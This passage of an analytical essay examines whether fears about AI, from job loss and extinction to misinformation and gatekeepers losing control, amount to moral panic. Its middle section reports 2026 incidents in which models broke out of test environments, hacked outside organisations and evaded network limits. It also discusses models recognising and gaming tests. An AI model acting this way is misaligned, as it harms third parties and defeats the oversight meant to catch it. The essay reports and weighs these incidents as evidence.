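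Fear of unemployment is harder to judge. Andreessen considers it a very old mistake. He argues that when a machine makes workers more productive, prices fall, customers spend what they save on other things, and employers hire people to make those things. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Andreessen points to recent alarms over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and says that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

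The total doesn't show local losses. Economists have estimated that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States about two million jobs between 1999 and 2011, and many of the towns that lost factories did not recover, so people there had been right to worry. The argument also depends on people doing the new work. If AI can do the new jobs as well as a person and for less money, the extra spending will go to more AI. Andreessen considers this possibility and answers that the cycle would repeat, but that doesn't explain why anyone would hire a person the next time.

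Job losses attributed to AI have been modest so far. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, American employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in 2026. Employers ordinarily lay off more than 1.5 million people a month in total, and some may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but most people in Pew's surveys were forecasting the next 20 years, and one year of layoffs can't refute that forecast.

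The fear of extinction can't be measured against past deaths. Whether it is out of proportion depends on the size of the risk, and Andreessen doubts that anyone can say anything scientific about that.

### Andreessen's demand for a test

In the a16z essay, Andreessen asks people who fear AI what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was close. He says they mostly don't answer, except to tell him he can't prove that the harm they fear won't happen.

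That demand is fair, and in 2023 there was little evidence to meet it. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but the fear of it depends on narrower claims that people can check. For AI to cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, it would have to be capable of enormous damage and act in ways its developers had not authorised, and the developers would have to fail to stop it.

Andreessen called the fear a "category error". He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system doesn't have to be alive to work against people. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent. Andreessen's claim that people control AI is a testable prediction, and several events in 2026 counted against it.

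In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had exploited security flaws during an internal test of their hacking ability and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked four other services. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its Claude model had broken into three organisations during similar tests, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A configuration error had connected them to the internet. On 20 September an OpenAI research model still in training got around its network restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website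 names into numerical addresses, and gained limited internet access.

These incidents show that AI systems sometimes take unauthorised actions against real organisations, and that leading companies can fail to contain them. They don't show that a model wanted to hurt anyone. In the July cases, the developers had set the models hacking tasks, and the models continued them outside the permitted area. The incidents also don't show that a model could kill large numbers of people or would try to.

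The hypothesis would also look much weaker if models became more capable while such incidents became rarer, or if auditors reliably caught faults that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a case for safety whose claims outsiders can challenge one by one. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against their developers' intentions) that nobody has noticed. If an auditor found a hidden ability or tendency of that kind, the corresponding claim would no longer hold.

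Models can often detect when someone is testing them, which is a serious difficulty. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that this had become "a daily fact" of the work. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results are less reassuring than they appear, though bad results still count as evidence. Anthropic's report lists this problem among its limitations.

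AI companies have tried to define the danger zone by setting thresholds. In August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its coming Astra model would reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as "Critical". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that would require any AI company to prove it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of ability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

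Thresholds are useful only if someone applies them honestly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data when it examined one of the company's thresholds, which was meant to give early warning that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Andreessen's questions now have answers, but the companies still largely decide for themselves when they have reached the danger zone.

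### Warnings from the people who build it

In Cohen's account, editors, bishops and politicians condemn a group of outsiders, such as the Mods. Many of the most prominent warnings about AI, by contrast, come from the people who make it. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both said that AI could end human life, and Altman signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

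Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think concern about AI is partly salesmanship. They distinguish "Panic-as-a-Business", in which campaigners raise money to prevent the end of the world, from "AI Panic Marketing", in which a company implies that its product must be extraordinary if it needs so much control. They point out that a *New York Times* profile of Anthropic's anxious staff appeared on the day the company launched a new chatbot.

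In November 2026 Luccioni and LaCroix developed this into a theory of an inverted moral panic. Unlike in a classic moral panic, they argue, company leaders and investors raise the alarm themselves, and the target is an imaginary, all-powerful machine rather than a despised group of people. The alarm benefits the companies in several ways. A technology that could destroy civilisation must be powerful, which attracts investors. Fear of it supports strict licensing, which established companies can afford and small ones can't. And a public arguing about future superintelligence gives less attention to electricity use, pollution, the copying of artists' work and surveillance.

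They argue that because the vague term "AI" covers everything from a small program that models the climate to a chatbot, people come to think of it as one mysterious thing with a will of its own. They cite the Hugging Face incident as an example, saying that talk of a "rogue" AI made OpenAI's security failure look like a quirk of the technology, when ordinary rules on cybersecurity and product safety should have applied.

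OpenAI is responsible for what its models did, but that doesn't make the models harmless. The models' behaviour and the company's negligence can both be real problems, and a regulator would want to know about each.

Companies also don't always describe such failures as this theory predicts. After its models had broken into other organisations, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It later retreated from that statement. A company that wanted to advertise its product as dangerously powerful would have had good reason to blame misaligned goals instead.

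The order of events also counts against the marketing explanation. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, ten months before OpenAI was announced and years before it had anything to sell. Some of the people who warn about AI also don't work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. The warnings have also had results that hurt AI companies, including widespread distrust of the industry and local bans on the data centres it needs.

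Luccioni and LaCroix's argument can hold even if some warnings are sincere, since companies could profit from fears that their leaders really have. But showing that companies benefit from the alarm doesn't show that the alarm is excessive. Luccioni and LaCroix treat the catastrophic scenarios as speculative throughout, and their case for calling the reaction a panic depends more on that assumption than on anything they show about the companies.

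### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Their claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is one of the easier parts of their account to test. If it were true of the public, people should have become less interested in present harms after three years of hearing about extinction.

The polls don't fit that pattern. When Pew let people explain their worries, they most often mentioned lost skills and weaker relationships. Even just after the September warnings, more Quinnipiac respondents feared people misusing AI than AI agents acting alone. During the same period, opposition to data centres over water, power and cost became a national political issue.

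This evidence about people's worries can't show what they would have thought if nobody had mentioned extinction. It also provides little information about legislators, whose time is more limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on discrimination by hiring software. Luccioni and LaCroix assert that lawmakers have neglected present harms for this reason, but they don't measure whether this has happened.

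### Do the developers mean it?

Andreessen advises readers to watch what AI developers do and ignore what they say. Some of the developers' actions since he gave that advice have been expensive.

Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on the first stage of training models. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing. He has also called for a temporary ban on improving models, which would probably reduce the value of the stake he still owns in OpenAI.

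*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A marketing department might tolerate the extinction estimate, but it is hard to see what a company about to sell shares would gain from admitting that it lacks such a plan.

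Some conservatives think the resignation was a political operation. PJ Media (2026) repeats an investigator's observations that the *Wall Street Journal* had the story 18 minutes before Coxon posted it, that three advocates of AI regulation promoted the post within 15 minutes, and that Coxon had once received a scholarship from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, who funds such advocacy. If these details are correct, Coxon prepared his announcement and had allies, as people who resign in protest often do. PJ Media also says that Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, which would mean he was funding a campaign against his own financial interests.

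David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi notes that Robinson worries mostly about failures more mundane than extinction, so his resignation is hard to attribute to an apocalyptic belief.

Sincerity doesn't make any of these people right. Fredric Wertham also seems to have been sincere in his alarm about comic books. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and colleagues who talk mainly to one another may drift towards the same number. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its competitors, though he feared that it would under pressure. The resignations do count against the idea that the alarm, at least among the companies' staff, is only a sales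 technique.

The companies' own sacrifices are harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold for longer. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the research model reached the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, commits the company to safety checks that will slow its releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring also takes up computing power, which the company could have used for research or customers.

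These pauses are better evidence of a real problem than of a belief in extinction. A chemical company would also stop production after a leak that reached its neighbours, if only because of the lawsuits. OpenAI had victims to satisfy and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is also the main source for how much the pauses cost. Still, a company would be unlikely to stop its most valuable work for 11 days just to improve its advertising, and OpenAI was responding to a specific incident that it had to fix.

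Anthropic's record is harder to reconcile with the view that the warnings are sincere. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* describes a study in which METR used about 11 weeks of internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought the main reason was probably that AI was helping with the research. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

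Critics add that Anthropic has made computing deals worth $500 billion and has abandoned a commitment to slow down alone if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei has answered by listing decisions that went against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a model called Mythos, supporting a California safety law and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

Outsiders can infer little about what Anthropic's leaders believe from the company's speed. A company might race ahead because it secretly thought the danger was nonsense, or because it believed in the danger but expected a less careful competitor to win if it stopped. Amodei asked all the companies to slow down together, so continuing until they agree isn't strictly inconsistent with his request, although it is also very convenient for Anthropic.

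### An outside check on the risk

People's motives don't show whether the fear is out of proportion, so assessments by people who don't profit from the technology are more useful. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July.

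Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to its success in training the models to behave. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

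The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions at its request. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had also raised its own rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", and had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

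On this assessment, anyone who expected the models of July 2026 to wipe out humanity was overestimating the danger. But Quinnipiac's question about human survival concerned future AI systems. METR's reassurance does not cover those systems, because it is based mostly on the limits of existing models, which their developers are rapidly improving.

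## Is the concern about elites losing control of information?

Fear of AI-made falsehoods is easier to test against evidence than fear of extinction. Some writers think it comes mainly from people who used to decide what the public read and heard. The World Economic Forum, which hosts politicians and executives at Davos each January, surveyed about 1,500 experts, who ranked false information, amplified by AI, as the world's top risk for the next two years. Jacob Mchangama responded in UnHerd's *Beware the WEF's new misinformation panic* (2024) that traditional gatekeepers worry whenever a new technology lets the public get information without going through them.

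His argument, which other writers share in outline, has four premises:

1. A new medium lets more people speak, or lets them find things out without going through a gatekeeper.
2. Gatekeepers therefore lose authority.
3. They describe their own loss as a danger to everyone.
4. They seek control over speech in the new medium.

One view is that alarm about AI and information mostly expresses gatekeepers' fear of losing control, and that the public should discount it. Writers who take roughly this view disagree about which elites are afraid, and some of them think AI is dangerous for other reasons.

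### Who is supposed to be afraid?

Mchangama and the American legal scholar Jeff Kosseff describe the warnings before the 2024 elections as the peak of a wave of elite panic. Reason published their account, *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"*, as an excerpt from their 2026 book *The Future of Free Speech*. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people voted. An unnamed EU official spoke of "tsunami levels" of disinformation. A month before the European elections, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a "European democracy shield" that would detect foreign propaganda and have platforms remove it. The official monitors then found no major last-minute incident, and Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects people predicted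 for that year's elections did not happen. Mchangama and Kosseff say much the same happened in 2019, when von der Leyen's predecessor warned that the risk of manipulation had never been higher.

This is good evidence that officials overestimated a danger twice, but it doesn't show why. Jourová may have feared for her own authority, or she may have misjudged a new technology. Von der Leyen had a conflict of interest, because she was seeking a second term while asking for power over political content, but she could still have been sincere.

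The Cato Institute extends the argument to misinformation in general, pointing out that few of the claims people call misinformation are provably false. Many are one-sided, unproven or missing context, so anyone who polices them ends up deciding political disputes. One of its examples is Hamilton 68, a public dashboard whose creators claimed in 2017 to be tracking more than 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence operations. Hundreds of news stories cited it, but Twitter staff who looked at the accounts found them "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Another example is the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Officials and journalists dismissed it as a conspiracy theory and some platforms banned it, yet the origin of the virus is still unresolved.

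That argument is weaker against deepfakes. A politician either said the words in a recording or didn't, and nobody has to weigh the context to find out. Satire is the hard case, since a parody is also a fabrication.

Cato supports its view with a long history of rulers who feared free speech, from Cicero, who blamed the fall of Athens on the excessive liberty of its assemblies, to the Inquisition. Like other lists of false alarms, this history leaves out cases such as Weimar Germany, whose government had good reason to keep the Nazis off the radio.

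In the a16z essay, Marc Andreessen criticizes efforts to restrict what AI systems may say. Social media companies employ "trust and safety" teams to remove hate speech, false claims and other material. He says that governments and activists pressed these companies to suppress more and more, and that the same fight is now happening over AI under the name "AI alignment". He accepts some limits, since nearly every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he thinks any system of restrictions inevitably grows, and that the people who want to restrict AI belong to a small coastal American elite whose values most of the world doesn't share.

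Andreessen is wrong about the word "alignment". Researchers had used it for years before his essay to mean making powerful AI do what people intend, and many of them were worried about extinction rather than hate speech. Training a model not to break into other companies' computers has little to do with censorship. His point is stronger on politics and morals, because somebody has to decide how a chatbot answers questions about them. He expects AI to become the "control layer" for everything in the world, and his alarm about who will run it is also a fear of losing control of information.

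Kenan Malik, a British writer, sees a fear of democracy behind the fear of AI. His Observer article *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024) begins with *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which an atomic war leads to an unelected world government. One character, King Egbert, remarks that the governed will show their consent by silence. Malik uses "the Egbert manoeuvre" for the claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, free of democratic pressure. His main example is OpenAI, which kept the workings of ChatGPT secret. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, said this was necessary to stop malicious people from using it to do great harm. But the company's emails show that he had told Elon Musk much earlier that it was fine not to share the science, and that Musk had agreed.

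Malik argues that elites are gaining control and using fear to avoid scrutiny. He considers disinformation, mass surveillance, censorship and biased algorithms real problems because they help people in power strengthen their position. He wrote in March 2024 that AI models had negligible understanding of the world and were nowhere near superintelligent. His argument about secrecy doesn't depend on that judgement and would matter more if the models became powerful.

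Khalifa Said, who edits a Tanzanian news site, argues in The Chanzo's *The Uproar Over AI is an Elitist Panic* that established journalists call the use of AI lazy because they are afraid that many more people can now do their job. He considers a few technology companies' control of AI the greater danger. In 2017, many of his newsroom colleagues were suspicious of Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, although it could have eased the load on overworked editors. His story is first-hand evidence of professional resistance in one newsroom, though his colleagues may have had ordinary doubts about the software.

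### Why people expect others to be fooled

If elites fear an unsupervised public, they presumably think the public is easy to fool. Psychologists have studied this belief as part of the third-person effect.

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, ran two short online surveys in Britain and repeated both in the United States, with about 300 people each time. In the first survey, participants answered three questions about how serious a problem misinformation is. They also rated how well they themselves, their friends and family, and people in general could recognise false news. Altay and Acerbi used these ratings to calculate a score:

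third-person score = own ability − (ability of friends and family + ability of people in general) ÷ 2

People with higher third-person scores were more worried about misinformation. The correlation was 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations were weaker, between 0.01 and 0.17, for the study's four other factors: dislike of new technology, a belief that social problems have clear causes and simple solutions, a belief that the world is dangerous, and a belief that false news is hard for everyone to spot. A low opinion of people in general accounted for most of the link between the third-person score and worry, while participants' opinions of their friends and family hardly mattered. In the second survey, people who were more worried were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation.

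These relationships are modest, since all five factors together explained about a tenth of the differences in worry. The surveys also can't show which belief came first, because someone who reads about a successful hoax may conclude both that misinformation is dangerous and that other people are gullible. The surveys date from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so they concern false information in general rather than AI in particular.

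The participants may not even have been wrong about other people. Seventy-seven per cent thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they themselves were. In a representative sample of the public, many of them would have to be mistaken, because at most half of a population can be better than its typical member. But at least half of these participants had a bachelor's degree, and many may really have been better than average at spotting false news. Altay and Acerbi accept that some were right about themselves, but still think the participants' low opinion of others is too pessimistic, since other research has found that people are good at recognising false news in surveys and mostly avoid unreliable sources.

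The study poses a problem for the elite explanation because its participants were ordinary internet users, and they shared the low opinion of the public that Mchangama attributes to gatekeepers. Altay and Acerbi write that influence from the top can't fully explain why alarm about misinformation is so popular, and that politicians and the media more likely feed worries people already have. Their results therefore offer some support for the view that the alarm is exaggerated, but little for the view that elites created it.

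Self-flattery may be part of the cause. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, combined results from studies of advertising. For undesirable messages, such as most commercial and political advertisements, people thought others were more affected than themselves by 0.83 standard deviations, a large gap. For desirable messages, mainly advertisements for social causes, people thought they themselves were more affected, by 0.47 standard deviations. The second figure rests on only seven results, but it fits the idea that people like to see themselves as resistant to bad influences and open to good ones. This is a reason to be wary of anyone, official or neighbour, who predicts that other people will fall for something.

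People who think others are gullible don't necessarily want to control speech. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland for *Support for deepfake regulation* (2025). Participants thought deepfakes affected others much more than themselves, by 0.77 standard deviations, but how much they thought others were affected only weakly predicted their support for regulation. People who saw a higher risk, or who trusted institutions more, were also more likely to support it.

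People can also want restrictions to protect others rather than to hold on to authority. Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, asked 727 American adults about sexual, violent and alcohol-related media. Those who thought this media harmed other viewers were more likely to support censoring it. Researchers have explained this pattern as a wish to protect people, and an official who wants to ban deepfakes may have the same wish. That motive wouldn't make the ban wise, but it would weaken the claim that the official is defending a privilege.

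### Laws and court rulings

The claim that alarmed elites seek control over speech has better support. In UnHerd, Mchangama reports that governments around the world passed 91 laws against false or misleading information between 2016 and 2022, and that authorities arrested journalists and others who questioned official policy.

Much of Mchangama and Kosseff's evidence comes from Europe. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The European Commission said social media companies must also stop users from posting the outlets' material, which covered users who wanted to rebut it. The EU's General Court upheld the ban as necessary and stressed that it was temporary. Mchangama and Kosseff doubt that it is temporary, because one condition for lifting it is that Russia stop its propaganda against the EU.

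The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections. In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into X, formerly Twitter, partly over how it dealt with manipulated information. Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, poor records of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data, but not for leaving false posts up.

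Some national laws go further. Conklin's *A Review of The Future of Free Speech* describes a 2018 French law that lets judges remove misleading claims before an election, and a 2023 British law that makes it a crime to send false information intended to cause more than trivial harm. In 2024 Cyprus proposed up to five years in prison for spreading "fake news".

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled both for and against complaints over the use of a Polish election law, which requires courts to rule on allegedly untrue campaign statements within 24 hours. In 2019 it decided in favour of a man who had complained about his treatment under the law, but it accepted the law itself as a way to correct false claims quickly. Two years later it rejected a complaint from a local newspaper that had paid a fine under the law for printing unverified claims about a candidate for mayor.

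These European laws cover false information from any source, and the Russian ban does not concern AI. California's AB 2839 is more relevant. More than 20 American states have laws on deepfakes in elections, and this one, from 2024, barred people from distributing deceptive altered media about candidates. Governor Gavin Newsom had pushed for it after the online spread of a parody that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to call her the "ultimate diversity hire". A federal judge soon blocked most of the law while the case continued. According to Cato, the judge wrote that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" and hindered humour. He struck the law down in August 2025.

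Politicians who aren't worried about AI also try to suppress claims they consider false. In 2024 Florida's health department threatened television stations that ran an advertisement for abortion rights, which it called a "sanitary nuisance". A judge stopped the department and ruled that a state cannot excuse censorship by declaring political speech false.

In another American case, a federal appeals court found in 2023 that the White House and other agencies had probably violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech by pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Mchangama cited this as a consequence of elite panic. The Supreme Court later dismissed the case because the people suing couldn't show that officials had caused the removals, so it did not decide whether the pressure amounted to censorship.

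At least one law on AI-made falsehoods mainly protects private people rather than gatekeepers. In May 2025 President Trump signed a law that requires platforms to take down sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a request. The House had passed it 409 to 2. The victims include schoolgirls whose classmates share fake nude pictures of them, and those pictures don't weaken anyone's authority over public debate.

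The rulings can't show whether the fear of AI-made falsehoods is well founded. A judge who strikes down a deepfake law decides whether the state may ban that speech, but voters could still believe the fakes. Officials can also take the danger seriously without resorting to censorship. Conklin notes that Mchangama and Kosseff hold up Taiwan as a country that confronts disinformation without giving up its principles.

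### Can a self-interested fear be right?

Even if every official who warned about AI in 2024 was defending a privilege, the warnings could still have been correct. When printing spread, the Church correctly feared that it would lose authority.

Mchangama and Kosseff have a good reply to this objection. Conklin reports that they consider the impact of censorship more important than the reasons for it, so their case doesn't depend on motives. Cato likewise cites evidence about harm. By one estimate, false news makes up about 0.15 per cent of the average American's media diet, and most of the people who see it already agree with it. If false information does little damage and attempts to suppress it do more, the censors' motives hardly matter.

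But then the case depends on how large the damage is, and calling the concern elite panic adds very little. The average also hides extreme cases. Cato mentions the armed man who went to a Washington pizza restaurant in 2016 because he believed an online rumour, read by millions, that it was trafficking children. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes how some researchers no longer ask whether false information has powerful effects or almost none, and now think that particular falsehoods have effects in particular circumstances.

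Motives do matter when people have to decide whom to trust and have little other evidence. If officials would warn about a new medium whether or not it was dangerous, their warnings are weak evidence of whether it is. Reassurance from people who profit from AI is equally weak evidence.

### Ordinary people want limits too

Most people who want restrictions on false information are not gatekeepers. In a 2023 Pew poll that Cato itself cites, 55 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information, up 16 points from five years earlier. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84 per cent agreed that laws or other protections should stop people from using AI to copy someone's voice and appearance without permission. Pew also found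 that the public was about as worried as experts about inaccurate information from AI.

Proponents can answer that elites taught the public to be afraid, and some research supports them. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who learned about political parties' deceptive uses of AI became more likely to support immediately halting development of powerful AI. It made no difference whether their own party or the other one was responsible. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites American research in which alarmist talk about disinformation lowered confidence in democracy and increased support for limits on speech.

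Even mild precautions such as warning labels may add to the alarm. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Un)desirable shield*, surveyed 2,373 Americans about labels on AI-made falsehoods about both parties' 2024 candidates. People who saw the labels thought the falsehoods had a greater effect on the public and on themselves.

These findings show that warnings can increase fear, but accurate warnings do that too. Someone who wants stricter rules after learning that campaigns are using AI to deceive voters may be responding sensibly. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* describes the preference for safety as rational given the threats people perceive, although it warns of unintended consequences. Anyone claiming that elites misled the public would need evidence that the exaggerations alarmed people who would have stayed calm if they had heard an accurate account.

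The public also directs much of its distrust at elites. Altay and Acerbi cite a survey in which people worried most about false information from powerful sources such as elected politicians. Mchangama similarly complains that many lies come from the governments that want to decide what is true. People who fear that elites will lie to them are unlikely to have simply adopted the elites' fear of the public.

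### Elites on both sides

The word "elite" covers people who disagree about AI. Cato lists politicians, journalists, academics and people in the technology industry among those who spread alarm about misinformation. But Andreessen belongs to that industry, and both he and President Trump dismiss the alarm about AI.

Trump has nevertheless tried to influence the output of AI systems. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". An official can evidently want to control that output without being alarmed about AI.

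Advocates of free speech can be alarmed too. Conklin admires Mchangama and Kosseff's book but thinks they may be too alarmist about new technology. He quotes their warning that combining AI with neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) "brings us closer to a dystopian reality". He responds by citing past fears about printing, photography and anaesthesia, much as they do when responding to European officials.

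Proponents can reply that their theory concerns only gatekeepers, whose authority depends on controlling information, and not everyone with money or power. If it is right, elites should divide according to what they could lose, with editors and regulators alarmed and investors in AI relaxed. This is a better theory than the claim that elites in general are panicking, and surveys could test it. But it attributes both Andreessen's calm and Jourová's alarm to self-interest, so it gives no reason to believe either of them.

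It is also hard to say what some gatekeepers stand to lose, because they supply the new medium that threatens their role. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for copying its articles, then agreed in 2025 to license them to Amazon for use in AI.

The elite explanation also assumes that when gatekeepers lose authority, ordinary people gain it, as they gained some of it with printing. Malik and Said both think AI companies may keep the power for themselves, and Andreessen fears governments and activists will take it over.

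## Who is gaining and losing control of information flows through AI?

Gatekeepers could lose control of information to the public, to companies and governments, or to AI systems. Following a news report to its reader is one way to find out which is happening. Suppose a reporter learns from hospital records that a maternity ward has been turning women away at night.

When a news report appears in a newspaper, people make every decision about it. The reporter chooses which records and witnesses to use, an editor decides whether to print the story and on which page, and a sub-editor cuts it and writes the headline. Every reader gets the same version and knows whom to blame if it is wrong.

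On a social feed, the newspaper still writes the story, but someone has to post it, often with a comment that more people read than the article. Ranking software then determines whose screens it reaches, largely by predicting who will react. The company's engineers probably never see the story, but they affect what people read by choosing what the software should maximise. An audit cited by the economist Noah Smith in Asia Times found that Twitter's ranking showed people more angry posts about their political opponents than a chronological feed would have.

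The reader might ask a chatbot whether it is safe to give birth at that hospital. The chatbot searches for relevant pages, picks a few and uses them to write an answer. The reporter's work may supply one sentence of that answer, next to the hospital's denial. The company that runs the chatbot has already chosen the training material, trained the model to prefer certain kinds of answer, and written a "system prompt", standing instructions that most readers never see.

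| | Newspaper | Social feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Reporter and editor | Users who post, then ranking software | Search software and the model |
| Who ranks | Editor | Ranking software, towards a goal the company sets | The model, by what it puts first or leaves out |
| Who rewrites | Sub-editor | Users, in their comments | The model, under the company's instructions |
| Who sees the result | Every reader | Many users | One user and the company |

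The last row matters for anyone who wants to check for bias. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that researchers can study a social feed by collecting what it shows to public accounts, but they have to persuade users to donate their chatbot conversations. Anyone can buy a slanted newspaper and criticise it, but a slant in millions of private answers could go unnoticed for a long time.

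Search engines used to select and rank pages without rewriting them, but that is changing too. Roper reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* that Google already summarises publishers' articles and has tested replacing their headlines with its own. One media executive complained that Google was no longer just organising the web but "intervening in our journalism".

### Is AI a new kind of medium?

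The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is the first medium that can create and choose content itself. Earlier media, such as the printing press, needed people to write the content and decide what to publish. If Harari is right, people are losing control of information to AI itself as well as to the companies that own it.

Harari made a broader claim in a 2023 *New York Times* essay with the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes their statement that social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI and that humanity lost. They also warned that AI could soon swallow all of human culture. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article and is one of the critics who call the alarm a technopanic, objects that the three offered no evidence. The article also quotes a similar complaint from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology.

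The criticism is fair for the prediction about culture but not for the description of the medium. Models do generate text that no person wrote, and ranking software does select what people see, but this doesn't mean that the software has its own aims about what people should believe. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, compares the models to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and it can ruin people even though it has no aims. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a related argument that myths about AI hide its actual effects.

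The comparison with markets fits question-answering chatbots better than agents that act, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. For news, though, it raises useful questions about who builds the summary and what they leave out.

### Cheap text and video

AI has made it cheap to produce convincing text, pictures and video. This shifts some power from those with a studio or staff to anyone with a computer.

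The effect is clearest in war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire began on 8 April. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), parties to earlier conflicts had also used information as a weapon, but the volume and reach of manipulated content were far greater this time. AI does not account for all of it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described how AI-made footage of fake strikes circulated alongside real footage from older wars during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

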